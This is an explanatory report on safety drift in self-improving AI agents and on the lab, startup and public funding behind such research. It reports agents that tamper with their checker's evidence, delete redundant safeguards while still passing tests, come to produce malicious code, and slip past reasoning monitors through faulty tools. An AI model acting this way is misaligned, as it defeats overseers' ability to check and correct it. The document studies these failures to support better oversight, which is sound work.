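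An agent can also become less safe while its model stays the same. SE-Agent, a coding agent, worked on real software problems for three rounds and recorded strategies that helped. AFlow searched through 20 versions of a workflow for solving programming problems. The best version generated three answers and then combined them, favoring the most detailed one. When asked for malicious software, it favored a working program over a harmless imitation.

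| What changed | System | Refused harmful coding requests, before → after | Produced harmful code, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | SE-Agent | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
| Workflow | AFlow | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

Simple remedies helped only partly. When the researchers told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. Safety training after Absolute Zero raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before Absolute Zero.

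In another test, a simulated customer-service agent served users for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until between rounds 50 and 60, when it refunded an unreasonable request and received a high rating. It then associated refunds with good ratings, and its safety collapsed. The researchers used only ten test questions at a time, so the timing is approximate, but the case shows that safety drift can be sudden.

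The researchers also gave leading models of 2025 a written history in which a bad action had earned good feedback. The models repeated the action in more than 60% of cases and never took it without the history. The researchers wrote these histories themselves, so the result shows that memory can mislead an agent but doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

The results for tools are harder to interpret. Agents built a tool for one task and reused it on a similar task where security mattered, such as unpacking a file that might overwrite parts of the system. Across eight models, 65.5% of attempts were unsafe. But the main results compare the models with one another, not with an agent that builds no tools, so they can't show that self-improvement made the agents worse. The agents were also poor at spotting malicious code hidden in public software. The best model refused to adopt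 it only 7.28% of the time, though the rate rose to 69% when the prompt asked it to check for safety first.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a 1% loss of safety compliance per generation would add up to a 40% loss after 50 generations. The arithmetic is right, since 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.6, but a real decline need not continue at a constant rate. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) tracked refusals in three families of models during 500 steps of self-training. The models initially refused 96–99% of harmful requests, and this rate fell by 15 to 20 percentage points within 200 steps. If it had kept falling at the same proportional rate, it would have ended at about 60%, but it levelled off at 70–75%, which is still a serious loss.

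### Comparison with an agent that did not change

A drop in safety between two tests does not prove that self-improvement caused it. Agents behave differently from one run to the next, and some would have failed the later test anyway. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to the work of Shao and colleagues, and gives each self-improving agent a twin that cannot change itself.

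The agents were personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to emails, calendars, bank records and health records. Each agent could change its standing instructions, the way it handled memory, or its tools, but only one of the three. The model's weights stayed fixed. An agent first did five ordinary tasks, with feedback that encouraged it to save what it had learned. The researchers then switched off self-improvement and gave the agent five tasks that tested safety. One agent had written a tool that hid personal details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

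The study used 48 such sequences and three models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. The self-improving agents completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for their twins. They also behaved unsafely in 43.9% of those tasks, while the twins never did.

The twins had zero failures because of how the tests were selected. Das and colleagues were looking for failures that self-improvement could cause, so their software took safety tests that the twin had passed and rewrote them up to five times, searching for versions that only the self-improving agent failed. It is fairer to compare results across all the versions the software tried. The self-improving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and the twins failed 833 (24.3%). In 242 cases only the twin failed. Self-improvement therefore still appears to make failures more common, but by about a third. This figure may overstate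 the increase in everyday use, because all the versions came from a search for failures.

Das and colleagues also tried to trace each failure to something the agent had saved, by asking a language model to judge the connection. They acknowledge that their comparison supports only the claim that the failure came from self-improvement as a whole. To blame a particular note or tool, they would need a twin that differs only in that note or tool. For a single failure, a developer could easily make one by deleting the suspect file, then run the test again.

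Agents that changed their tools failed most often, in 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for those that changed their instructions and 37.1% for those that changed their memory. A likely reason is that an agent can reconsider a bad note when it reads it, but runs a bad tool without reviewing it.

### Drift in the agent and drift in its evaluator

In both studies the agents had no influence over the standard of safety. A system that revises its own tests needs a further comparison, which *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* describes. The developer saves old versions of both the agent and its evaluator and tests every combination. Suppose the measured rates of unsafe behaviour are:

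| | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 10% | 5% |
| New agent | 16% | 8% |

A developer who always uses the latest evaluator will record a fall from 10% to 8% and conclude that the agent has become safer. In fact it has become less safe according to both evaluators. The new evaluator is more lenient, since it halves the rate for an agent that has not changed. If r(S, J) is the unsafe rate of agent S according to evaluator J, then

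agent drift = r(S₁, J₀) − r(S₀, J₀) = 16% − 10% = 6 points

evaluator drift = r(S₀, J₁) − r(S₀, J₀) = 5% − 10% = −5 points

An evaluator that never changes can also push an agent toward harmful behavior. Suppose an agent proposes two updates, one that would lead to harmful actions 10% of the time and one that would do so 30% of the time. If the evaluator always picks the more harmful update because it completes more tasks, the selected update's rate of harmful actions is 10 percentage points above the average of the two proposals. A developer can detect this only by keeping the rejected updates and testing them too.

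### How open-ended these agents are

None of these studies measured how well an observer could predict the agents' later versions, so none can show that the agents meet Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness. If each version of an agent counts as an artifact, learnability is plausible, because a new version is usually an edited copy of the last. Novelty is more doubtful. AFlow ran for 20 rounds, and the agents in SEABench stopped changing after five tasks, so at most they were finitely open-ended, with short horizons.

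Longer runs might not help. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that self-revision levels off when the set of changes an agent can reach is fixed, and can keep accelerating only if that set grows. Current coding agents do level off, but human programmers levelled off in the same way before they had AI tools, so the data can't show that a fixed set of changes is the cause.

The customer-service agent might meet the definition for the same poor reason as the coin-tosser, if customers' complaints and ratings depend on chance and their effects accumulate in its memory.

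Sheth and colleagues place agents that change themselves on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended systems, and say that many of the risks of open-ended systems apply to these agents in weaker form. The experiments support this for one risk, that an agent keeps an unsafe change. They provide much less evidence about systems that continually invent new kinds of behaviour, because researchers tested only for harms they already had in mind.

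### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can act without affecting real accounts or machines. It protects against harm a new version might do before anyone has examined it. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping agents in sandboxes, or limiting what they can do outside, until oversight improves. But sandboxes are less realistic, and an agent that behaves well in one may still fail when conditions change.

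Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a failure of this kind in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. (This is Yunbei Zhang, not the Zhang who led the work on the Darwin Gödel Machine.) For example, a program might check a user's permission before every protected action. A language model then rewrites it to save money, so that it reuses the first answer until the user's access token changes. The new program passes every test. Later, the service lets people delegate their permissions, so a manager can withdraw an employee's access without changing the employee's token. The program then keeps using the old answer and allows actions the employee no longer has permission to take.

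In the experiment, three language models optimised programs for four generations before the researchers introduced a new rule of this sort. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 took unauthorised actions under the new rule. The original, slower programs all remained correct. More testing under the old rules would not have revealed the problem, because the optimised programs were safe under those rules.

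Ecoffet and colleagues propose an inexpensive way to study the gap between simulation and reality for robots and other physical systems. Researchers could train agents in a rough simulator and test them in a more accurate one, or change the physical constants in POET's obstacle courses after training. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that a second simulator is an imperfect substitute for reality.

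### Recorded lineage

A developer who has a record of every version, its parent and its test results can restore a version from before an unsafe change. Zhang and colleagues tested how much such a record helps when a system uses it automatically. They ran 48 searches using archive and selection code taken partly from the Darwin Gödel Machine, and changed the permission rules during each search.

In 22 of the searches, an unsafe program remained the system's first choice to the end, although the archive always contained a correct one. The system was still ranking programs by scores from before the rules changed. When the researchers retested the archived programs and updated their scores, all 48 searches chose a correct program. On a separate set of tests, 3 of the 48 choices were unsafe, compared with 25 without the update. An archive is therefore of limited use for safety unless somebody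 keeps its scores current.

A developer must also decide what should run when every new proposal fails its tests. Many systems would keep the current version, even if it has failed too. In 14 such cases, keeping the current version never restored safety, while returning to the original always did. Returning to the original loses later improvements, but a system can instead go back to the best earlier version that passes the current tests. In the main experiment, systems that did this ended with correct programs that cut running costs by more than 43% on average, not counting the tests.

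Reversing a change to an agent does not undo all of its effects. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes how agents can turn a task completed unsafely into a reusable skill. Deleting the original memory of the task would leave that skill in place. A developer would have to trace everything the agent built from the memory, and might lose useful skills along with the harmful ones. Restoring a robot's earlier software also does not repair any physical damage the robot has caused.

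### Human selection and the limits of review

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that people could choose which artifacts an open-ended search builds on, change its incentives as it runs, or stop a dangerous agent. This addresses the problem that nobody can specify the search's goals in advance. Earlier experiments found that human choices made novelty search more efficient, but we don't yet know whether they also make its products safer. These interventions would also take people's time.

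Suppose a system produces 2,000 artifacts a day, two of them harmful, and people can check 100. If they choose at random and always recognise a harmful artifact when they see it, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1,900/2,000) × (1,899/1,999) ≈ 9.8%

To raise the chance to 90% by random checks, they would have to examine 1,368 artifacts a day.

An automatic filter can help by selecting which artifacts people check. Let r be the chance that it flags a given harmful artifact, and suppose people check everything it flags. If the filter's mistakes on the two harmful artifacts are independent, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − r)². This reaches 90% when r is about 68%. To keep the number of artifacts people check within 100, the filter must also flag no more than about 4.9% of the harmless ones.

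Das and colleagues built a monitor that comes fairly close. It reads an agent's written reasoning for signs of risk. In a test on Kimi K2.5, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs (70.9%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones (9.7%). At those rates, it would flag about 196 of the 2,000 artifacts, nearly twice as many as people could check.

| Method | Artifacts checked per day | Chance of catching at least one |
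|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 100 | 9.8% |
| Random choice | 1,368 | 90% |
| Monitor, random choice among flagged artifacts | 100 | 59% |
| Monitor, all flagged artifacts | 196 | 92% |

A developer could therefore exceed 90% by using this monitor and doubling the number of reviewers, which is much cheaper than employing nearly fourteen times as many. But the calculation is optimistic in several ways. The monitor caught only 54.8% of failures in agents that had changed their tools, because an agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the tool. At that rate, checking every flagged artifact gives only an 80% chance of catching at least one of the two harmful ones. If only one is caught, the other can still do damage. To catch both with 90% probability, r would have to be about 95%.

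The independence assumption is especially doubtful for self-improving agents, because they copy and edit earlier versions. If one harmful artifact is a near copy of the other, a filter that misses one will probably miss both. In the extreme case, where the filter always catches both or misses both, the chance of catching at least one is r, so a 90% chance would require a filter that recognises 90% of harmful artifacts.

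### Limits on novelty and complexity

Another way to reduce reviewers' workload is to limit how quickly artifacts can change. Sheth and colleagues suggest setting budgets for novelty and complexity, and keeping searches close to behaviour already known to be safe. Both are meant to stop a system from changing faster than its overseers can follow.

A limit on the size of each step still lets an agent go anywhere eventually. If it takes random steps of one unit, it will typically be about 20 units from its starting point after 400 steps. A limit on the total distance from the start prevents this. But if only a finite number of noticeably different behaviours fit within that limit, the system must eventually stop producing new ones, so a strict enough limit ends open-endedness.

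Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, use a limit on total distance. They let the language model Qwen3-8B repeatedly improve its answers, turning feedback on each attempt into a prompt for the next. After each cycle they calculated a goal drift index, which compares the model's answers with its original ones:

GDI = 0.38 × meaning + 0.12 × vocabulary + 0.21 × structure + 0.29 × distribution

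The index's terms measure changes in an answer's meaning, wording, length and layout, and in the overall spread of recent answers. The researchers fitted the weights to a small set of examples that people had labelled as drifting or not. The process stops if the index exceeds 0.44, an answer breaks all its explicit constraints, or the risk of losing earlier gains becomes too high.

They ran up to 20 cycles on each of 189 tasks, split equally among programming, mathematics and truthful question answering. Quality scores rose by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness. The average index was below the limit in all three, at between 0.32 and 0.354. The answers never broke a constraint in programming or mathematics, but broke them 170 times in the truthfulness tasks, most often by making things up.

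These results do not show that the safeguards worked, because Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same process without them. The researchers say only that the process would probably have drifted more. The paper also gives two incompatible figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks that settled within 20 cycles.

A deeper problem is that an index based on distance is better at detecting that a model has changed than at detecting whether the change matters. Suppose a model rewrites a harmless answer as a long list, with component scores of 0.1 for meaning, 0.5 for vocabulary, 1 for structure and 0.5 for distribution. The index is 0.453, so the process stops. If the model instead removes the word "not" from "do not share the password", all four scores may be close to zero, so the process could continue.

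Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their method would have to be recalibrated for new kinds of tasks or models, and many ethical constraints are hard to write down. Checking truthfulness often takes human judgement, which can also drift. If the original model had bad values, the index would reward it for keeping them. They also doubt that human oversight would remain effective for very capable or deceptive systems, and call their method necessary but insufficient.

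Ecoffet and colleagues propose a more direct test of whether limits can work, in which a search must find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. The test would also measure how many useful behaviours the search misses because of this limit.

### Repeated evaluation

A developer can also test every new version before accepting it, which worked well in at least one experiment. *DoppelVet* (2026) describes a method that judges a proposed version by comparison rather than in isolation. Over ten generations of self-improvement, an agent without such checks accepted a harmful change in 47.4% of runs. With DoppelVet the figure was 0.86%, and no run ended with the agent less safe than at the start.

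As a trade-off, DoppelVet missed about one in ten opportunities for a safe update. It may also work less well in other settings. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect, it scored 0.97 at recognising unsafe changes in one set of tests, but only 0.69 in another, which involved tools for a retail business.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if an agent's possible updates are unrestricted, any program that always reaches a decision will either miss some real improvements or accept some updates that aren't improvements. If the number of proposed updates and the test are both limited, a program can check every update, but it can guarantee only a better test score, and the agent's true performance may fall as that score rises.

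A safety test can also miss the loss of a backup safeguard. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied an assistant that kept login details for several people, with four written rules to stop it from using the wrong ones. Two of the rules were each enough on its own to prevent this, so the assistant could delete one and still pass a safety test. In one run, three deletions in a row passed the tests. The final assistant misused login details in 2.5% of cases with its usual model, but in 57.5% when the researchers switched it to a weaker one.

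Larger tests can make this worse when the rule for accepting changes does not measure safety. In a second environment, one safeguard lowered task success by 15 percentage points, and the rule required a statistically significant improvement in task success. With 20 tasks per test, all six agents stayed protected because the test was too small to detect the benefit of deleting the safeguard. With 40 tasks, the benefit became detectable, and all six lost their protection.

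A study by So and colleagues found two remedies. The developer can make the safety rules impossible to edit, which also prevents improvements to them, or can test each new version several more times with one safeguard removed. The results provide little evidence of how often agents would delete safeguards unprompted, because the researchers' own program proposed the deletions in 393 of the 411 runs.

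### Overseers that adapt

Repeating a test stops being informative once an agent has moved beyond what the test covers. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives an example from a system called SEAR. When one saved program for recognising success judged later attempts, 91% of those it passed had failed. Sheth and colleagues therefore suggest overseers that learn alongside the system they watch and might be open-ended themselves.

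SEAR is evidence that evaluators need to change, but not that adaptive overseers will work. Without a fixed standard, a developer can't tell whether an agent has become safer or the overseer has become more lenient, so they would have to keep testing old agents with each new version of the overseer. The overseer and the agent may also become specialised to each other. An overseer that learns only from one agent's tricks may miss tricks that agent never tried.

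The agent could also influence the overseer directly, as when a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers that its checking program relied on. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends that no component that can change should both propose and judge an update, and that any evaluator that can be revised should be checked against a measure of success the agent cannot rewrite. Someone still has to maintain that measure, which brings back some of the human work that automatic overseers were supposed to save.

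Ecoffet and colleagues expect a similar difficulty for tools that explain how an AI system works. Most such tools suit particular kinds of neural network, and an open-ended search may invent new kinds. They want methods that can make sense of an unfamiliar design automatically, but say that the problem is hard even to define. They also suggest training a controller to adjust a search's incentives towards a goal that researchers have specified completely. This would show whether researchers could steer the search once they had specified a goal, but it would not solve the problem of specifying human goals.

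The most ambitious version of an adaptive overseer would need no people. According to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, nobody yet knows whether a system can preserve a safety property from one cycle to the next when people have no input into its goals, feedback, updates or actions. Safety-oriented systems such as FailBank do not answer this question, because they rely on a teacher that stays fixed while the agent changes.

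## University posts, company jobs and public money

Tim Rocktäschel, DARK's principal investigator, helped to found Recursive, which aims to build AI that improves itself without human involvement (Pratty, 2026, *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m*). He had two other jobs before then and kept one of them.

### Two employers at once

In *Open-Endedness and World Models*, Rocktäschel (2025) introduced himself as a director and the Open-Endedness team lead at Google DeepMind, and a professor at UCL. He was also running DARK at the time, according to *Open-Endedness and General Intelligence*, Imperial College London's notice for an April 2025 seminar.

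The UCL DARK Lab lists three other researchers as faculty. Edward Grefenstette is an honorary professor, and Jack Parker-Holder and Roberta Raileanu are honorary lecturers. An honorary post is normally an unpaid title for someone whose main job is elsewhere.

When researchers have two employers, the affiliation on a paper can mislead. The 2024 Rainbow Teaming paper lists Rocktäschel and Parker-Holder under UCL. They also helped Hughes and colleagues write the paper that defined open-endedness, but that paper lists only Google DeepMind. Judging DARK's influence by papers with UCL's name on them would therefore leave out the definition that much of the later safety work relies on.

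Working with company researchers is the easiest benefit to document for students. Robert Kirk and Mikayel Samvelyan wrote their safety papers with colleagues at Meta, and Akbir Khan's co-authors included people at Anthropic. Access to computing power probably mattered too, though less for methods that need little of it, such as ACCEL, than for large world models such as Genie.

The lab's page lists titles and supervisors but no contract terms, so it doesn't show whether a company could delay a student's paper or veto a topic. Students with company co-authors did publish some unflattering results. Samvelyan and his colleagues at Meta reported that a Meta model they had trained to resist attacks was still vulnerable to new ones. This is some evidence that companies allowed criticism of their own products, but outsiders wouldn't know about any papers that a company had stopped.

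### Where former students went

By early 2026 the UCL DARK Lab listed five former doctoral students and the job each took next.

| Former student | Research | Next job |
|---|---|---|
| Akbir Khan | Debate between language models | Technical staff, Anthropic |
| Robert Kirk | Effects of RLHF | Research scientist, AI Security Institute |
| Mikayel Samvelyan | Rainbow Teaming | Research scientist, Google DeepMind |
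| Minqi Jiang | Prioritized Level Replay | Research scientist, Google DeepMind |
| Zhengyao Jiang | AIDE | Co-founder and chief executive, Weco AI |

The lab also lists 24 former master's students and gives a next step for 14 of them. Five began doctorates and eight went to companies, including Dominik Schmidt, who joined Weco AI. Alexandra Souly went to the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute.

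Of the 19 people whose next step is known, two went to an organisation that works mainly on safety. That number is a poor measure of how many work on safety, because the large AI companies also employ safety researchers, and a title such as "research scientist" can cover safety work or other research. The list also gives only each person's first job after DARK, and some may have moved since.

### Recursive

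Recursive was about four months old when reports of its funding appeared in April 2026. Pratty, citing the Financial Times, put the amount at $500 million, at a valuation of $4 billion. Google Ventures led the round and the chipmaker Nvidia took part. Rocktäschel had left Google DeepMind by then, but the funding still linked him to Google, because Google Ventures, now called GV, is the venture capital arm of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

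The company launched publicly on 13 May with $650 million and fewer than 30 staff, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026). Its valuation had risen to $4.65 billion. In July the company signed a multi-year, $410 million agreement with AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business.

Accounts of who founded Recursive differ. Pratty named only Rocktäschel and Richard Socher, the chief executive, who was previously chief scientist at the software company Salesforce. In *What happens when AI starts building itself?*, Brandom (2026) mentioned Peter Norvig, a well-known AI researcher, among those who had joined Socher. The text of the company's home page describes the co-founders' careers but doesn't name them. GV, an investor in Recursive, gives the fullest list in *Recursive Superintelligence*, which doesn't include Norvig: Socher, Rocktäschel,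 Jeff Clune, Alexey Dosovitskiy, Josh Tobin, Caiming Xiong, Yuandong Tian and Tim Shi. GV also reports that four Recursive employees wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine paper with Clune.

Rocktäschel explains Recursive's purpose with an idea from the science fiction writer Stanisław Lem, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. Lem wrote of an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to keep up with or understand as a whole. Recursive hopes to get past this barrier by automating research.

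The barrier is also a problem for oversight. If people already can't absorb what human scientists produce, a machine that makes discoveries faster will leave them further behind. Rocktäschel and his co-authors argued in 2024 that society needs systems whose products stay learnable for humans. To meet that standard, Recursive would have to automate explaining discoveries as well as making them, and people would need a way to check the explanations.

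### What Recursive promises on safety

Recursive promises on its home page to "prioritize safety" throughout. It adds that the system must help humanity flourish, by "maximizing the benefits while reducing risks". The company also says it is confident that "it is time to massively scale up safe, open-ended, recursively self-improving AI". Six years earlier, Clune co-wrote a paper that made few firm recommendations about safe open-ended AI because there was too little evidence.

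Clune writes in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that he has lost sleep over the question and counts himself among the people who worry about self-improving AI. He promises that Recursive will put safety and alignment first and will "scale those efforts as needed" as the technology becomes more powerful. Recursive itself would decide how much effort is needed. Neither his essay nor the home page names a test result that would make the company stop, or anyone outside it who could check.

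Clune gives three reasons for doing the work. He expects superintelligence to bring enormous benefits, such as cures for all diseases, and thinks they outweigh the risks. He believes humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, and that people who care about safety should therefore help build it. And he thinks open-ended methods can themselves make AI safer.

If the first reason is right, the second is hardly necessary, because the work would be worth doing even if nobody else did it. The claim of inevitability matters most to someone who suspects that the risks are larger than the benefits. Conitzer's game between two rivals can show how much it has to prove. In the version where a second project adds no further risk, starting is worth 1 − r whatever the rival does, and holding back costs r only if the rival starts. If the chance of that is p, starting is better when

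1 − r > −pr, or p > 1 − 1/r

The greater the danger, the more likely the rival must be to start for joining in to make sense. The chance that the rival will start has to be above one in three if r is 1.5, and above 90% if r is 10.

Clune has good reason for a high p, since OpenAI and Anthropic already use AI agents heavily in their own research. But p also depends on what companies like Recursive do, because a new company with $650 million gives every rival another reason to think it is in a race.

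The game also leaves out time. Even if self-improving AI is inevitable, it could arrive sooner because another capable team is working on it, leaving less time for safety research. Clune's second reason therefore works only if Recursive's contribution to safety outweighs the harm from speeding up development, which requires his third reason to hold.

### What it has published

Clune cites Rainbow Teaming and two projects he co-wrote in 2025, *Automated Capability Discovery* and *Foundation Model Self-Play*, as evidence that open-ended methods can help with safety. He says they can automatically find surprising abilities and failures in leading models, so that developers can fix the weaknesses.

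All three are older than the company's public launch. GV calls Rainbow Teaming a "continuous" safety loop, which is an overstatement, because the original study trained its target model once and then repeated the search once. An agent that keeps rewriting itself would need a new search after every change, and nobody has yet shown how well that works over hundreds of changes.

Recursive's own publications so far deal mainly with performance. When it published its first results in June, it also released artifacts from the runs, which is useful because others can inspect them. It chose benchmarks whose evaluators it could harden against cheating. That is sensible for a first test, but it avoids the more difficult case where nobody has a reliable evaluator.

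On 21 October Recursive released its first model, Flint, a free coding model that runs on a laptop. Constantin (2026) reported in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* that, according to the company, its automated research system had helped build nearly every part of Flint. Constantin also noted that some researchers fear self-improving AI could slip out of human control.

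Recursive's *Introducing Flint* gives results on six benchmarks of coding and instruction-following. In one, Flint had internet access, and the company counted any solution Flint looked up as a failure. This protects the accuracy of the score, with the same kind of care as in June. None of the benchmarks measures whether Flint will write malicious software on request, although Shao and colleagues found that self-improvement can make coding agents more willing to do so.

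Flint itself is probably not very dangerous. Recursive warns users that the model may need more guidance than larger commercial models, which anyone with bad intentions could use instead. But anyone may download and modify Flint, so Recursive can't later add a safeguard to copies people already have. If the company plans to release stronger models the same way, it will have to test them for harm first.

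### BOLD and the future of DARK

In June 2026, a month after Recursive's launch, the UK government announced up to £60 million for two AI research labs. The British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) connects Oxford, UCL and Imperial College London and has £30 million, according to Ntumba in *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*. David Barber of UCL leads the other lab, SOFAIR, which looks for new AI designs that run on widely available hardware, according to UKRI, the public body that funds both labs.

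The University of Oxford announced that BOLD's funding is for six years, so BOLD has about £5 million a year, or about £1 million for each of its five groups if they shared it equally. Recursive's $650 million is more than ten times BOLD's whole budget.

Jakob Foerster, an engineer at Oxford, is BOLD's founding director, and Rocktäschel is also one of its leaders. The University of Oxford (2026) pictured Foerster in its announcement with Antoine Cully of Imperial and two Oxford computer scientists, Anisoara Calinescu and Shimon Whiteson. The university says that more than 350 people came to the launch festival and that the lab's collaborators include the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. Nvidia has therefore backed both BOLD and Recursive.

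The UK government says BOLD is meant to build AI that learns more efficiently, adapts to new situations and navigates physical spaces. Ntumba adds that Cully's team will look beyond language models to tools for robotics, engineering, healthcare and scientific discovery.

The lab says its goal is to develop systems that "can operate safely and effectively in the real world" (quoted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Anisoara Calinescu and Professor Shimon Whiteson join new UK AI research*). This is an aim for the finished systems and does not commit any of the £30 million to safety research. Still, a robot that adapts well to new situations should cause fewer accidents, so some of BOLD's ordinary research will bear on robustness. Its relevance to specification or assurance is less obvious.

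DARK continues under its own name. It became one of BOLD's five groups after Rocktäschel had launched Recursive, and he remained a UCL professor. The lab also depends less on him than its size might suggest. Its page lists nine doctoral students, of whom five are affiliated students with a second adviser and one is a visitor. Foerster, BOLD's director, co-advises two of them, so he was already working with DARK before BOLD existed.

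DARK's connection with Google DeepMind is less certain. Rocktäschel no longer works there. Samvelyan and Minqi Jiang joined the company after their doctorates, and Parker-Holder gave it as his affiliation in 2024. The lab's page doesn't list outside employers for its honorary faculty, so it doesn't show whether any of them still works there.

### Safety researchers or capability researchers

One view is that all these moves bring safety knowledge to the places that need it most. Khan studied how a weak judge can supervise a stronger model, then joined a company that builds some of the strongest models. Kirk took his knowledge of fine-tuning to a government institute. The argument even applies to Recursive. Clune and four of its employees worked on the paper in which an agent got a perfect score by deleting the evidence its checker relied on, so they have more reason than most to keep such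 evidence out of an agent's reach.

The opposing view is that the same people also bring knowledge of how to make AI more capable, and that companies mostly pay them for that. Google DeepMind used Prioritized Level Replay to train AdA. Weco AI built AIDE to write better machine-learning programs, and Recursive has so far used its research system to make models faster and better at coding.

Part of the disagreement is about what would have happened without the lab's members. Many groups are automating AI research, and the Darwin Gödel Machine came from outside DARK, so companies would probably have found similar methods anyway. But others also worked on debate and red teaming, so by the same reasoning, DARK's safety work looks replaceable too.

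A better argument for the first view is that safety is the smaller field. Suppose, for illustration, that ten people work on capabilities for every one who works on safety. One new researcher would then increase the size of the safety field by ten times the percentage that one would add to capabilities. If a researcher's effect depends on that percentage, a lab could send several people into capabilities work for each one it sends into safety and still do more good than harm.

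This argument is stronger for the students than for Recursive's founders. A former student adds one researcher to a large organisation that would have carried on without them. The founders created a new organisation and raised $650 million for it, so their effect on capabilities could be much larger than that of a few extra employees elsewhere. Most of the safety work they cite in the company's defence predates its launch.

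Das and colleagues compared self-improving agents with identical copies that could not change. For fairly little money, Recursive could strengthen its case by running the same comparison on its own research system and publishing the result, including any safeguards the system lost as it changed. Its agreement with AWS should provide more than enough computing power.
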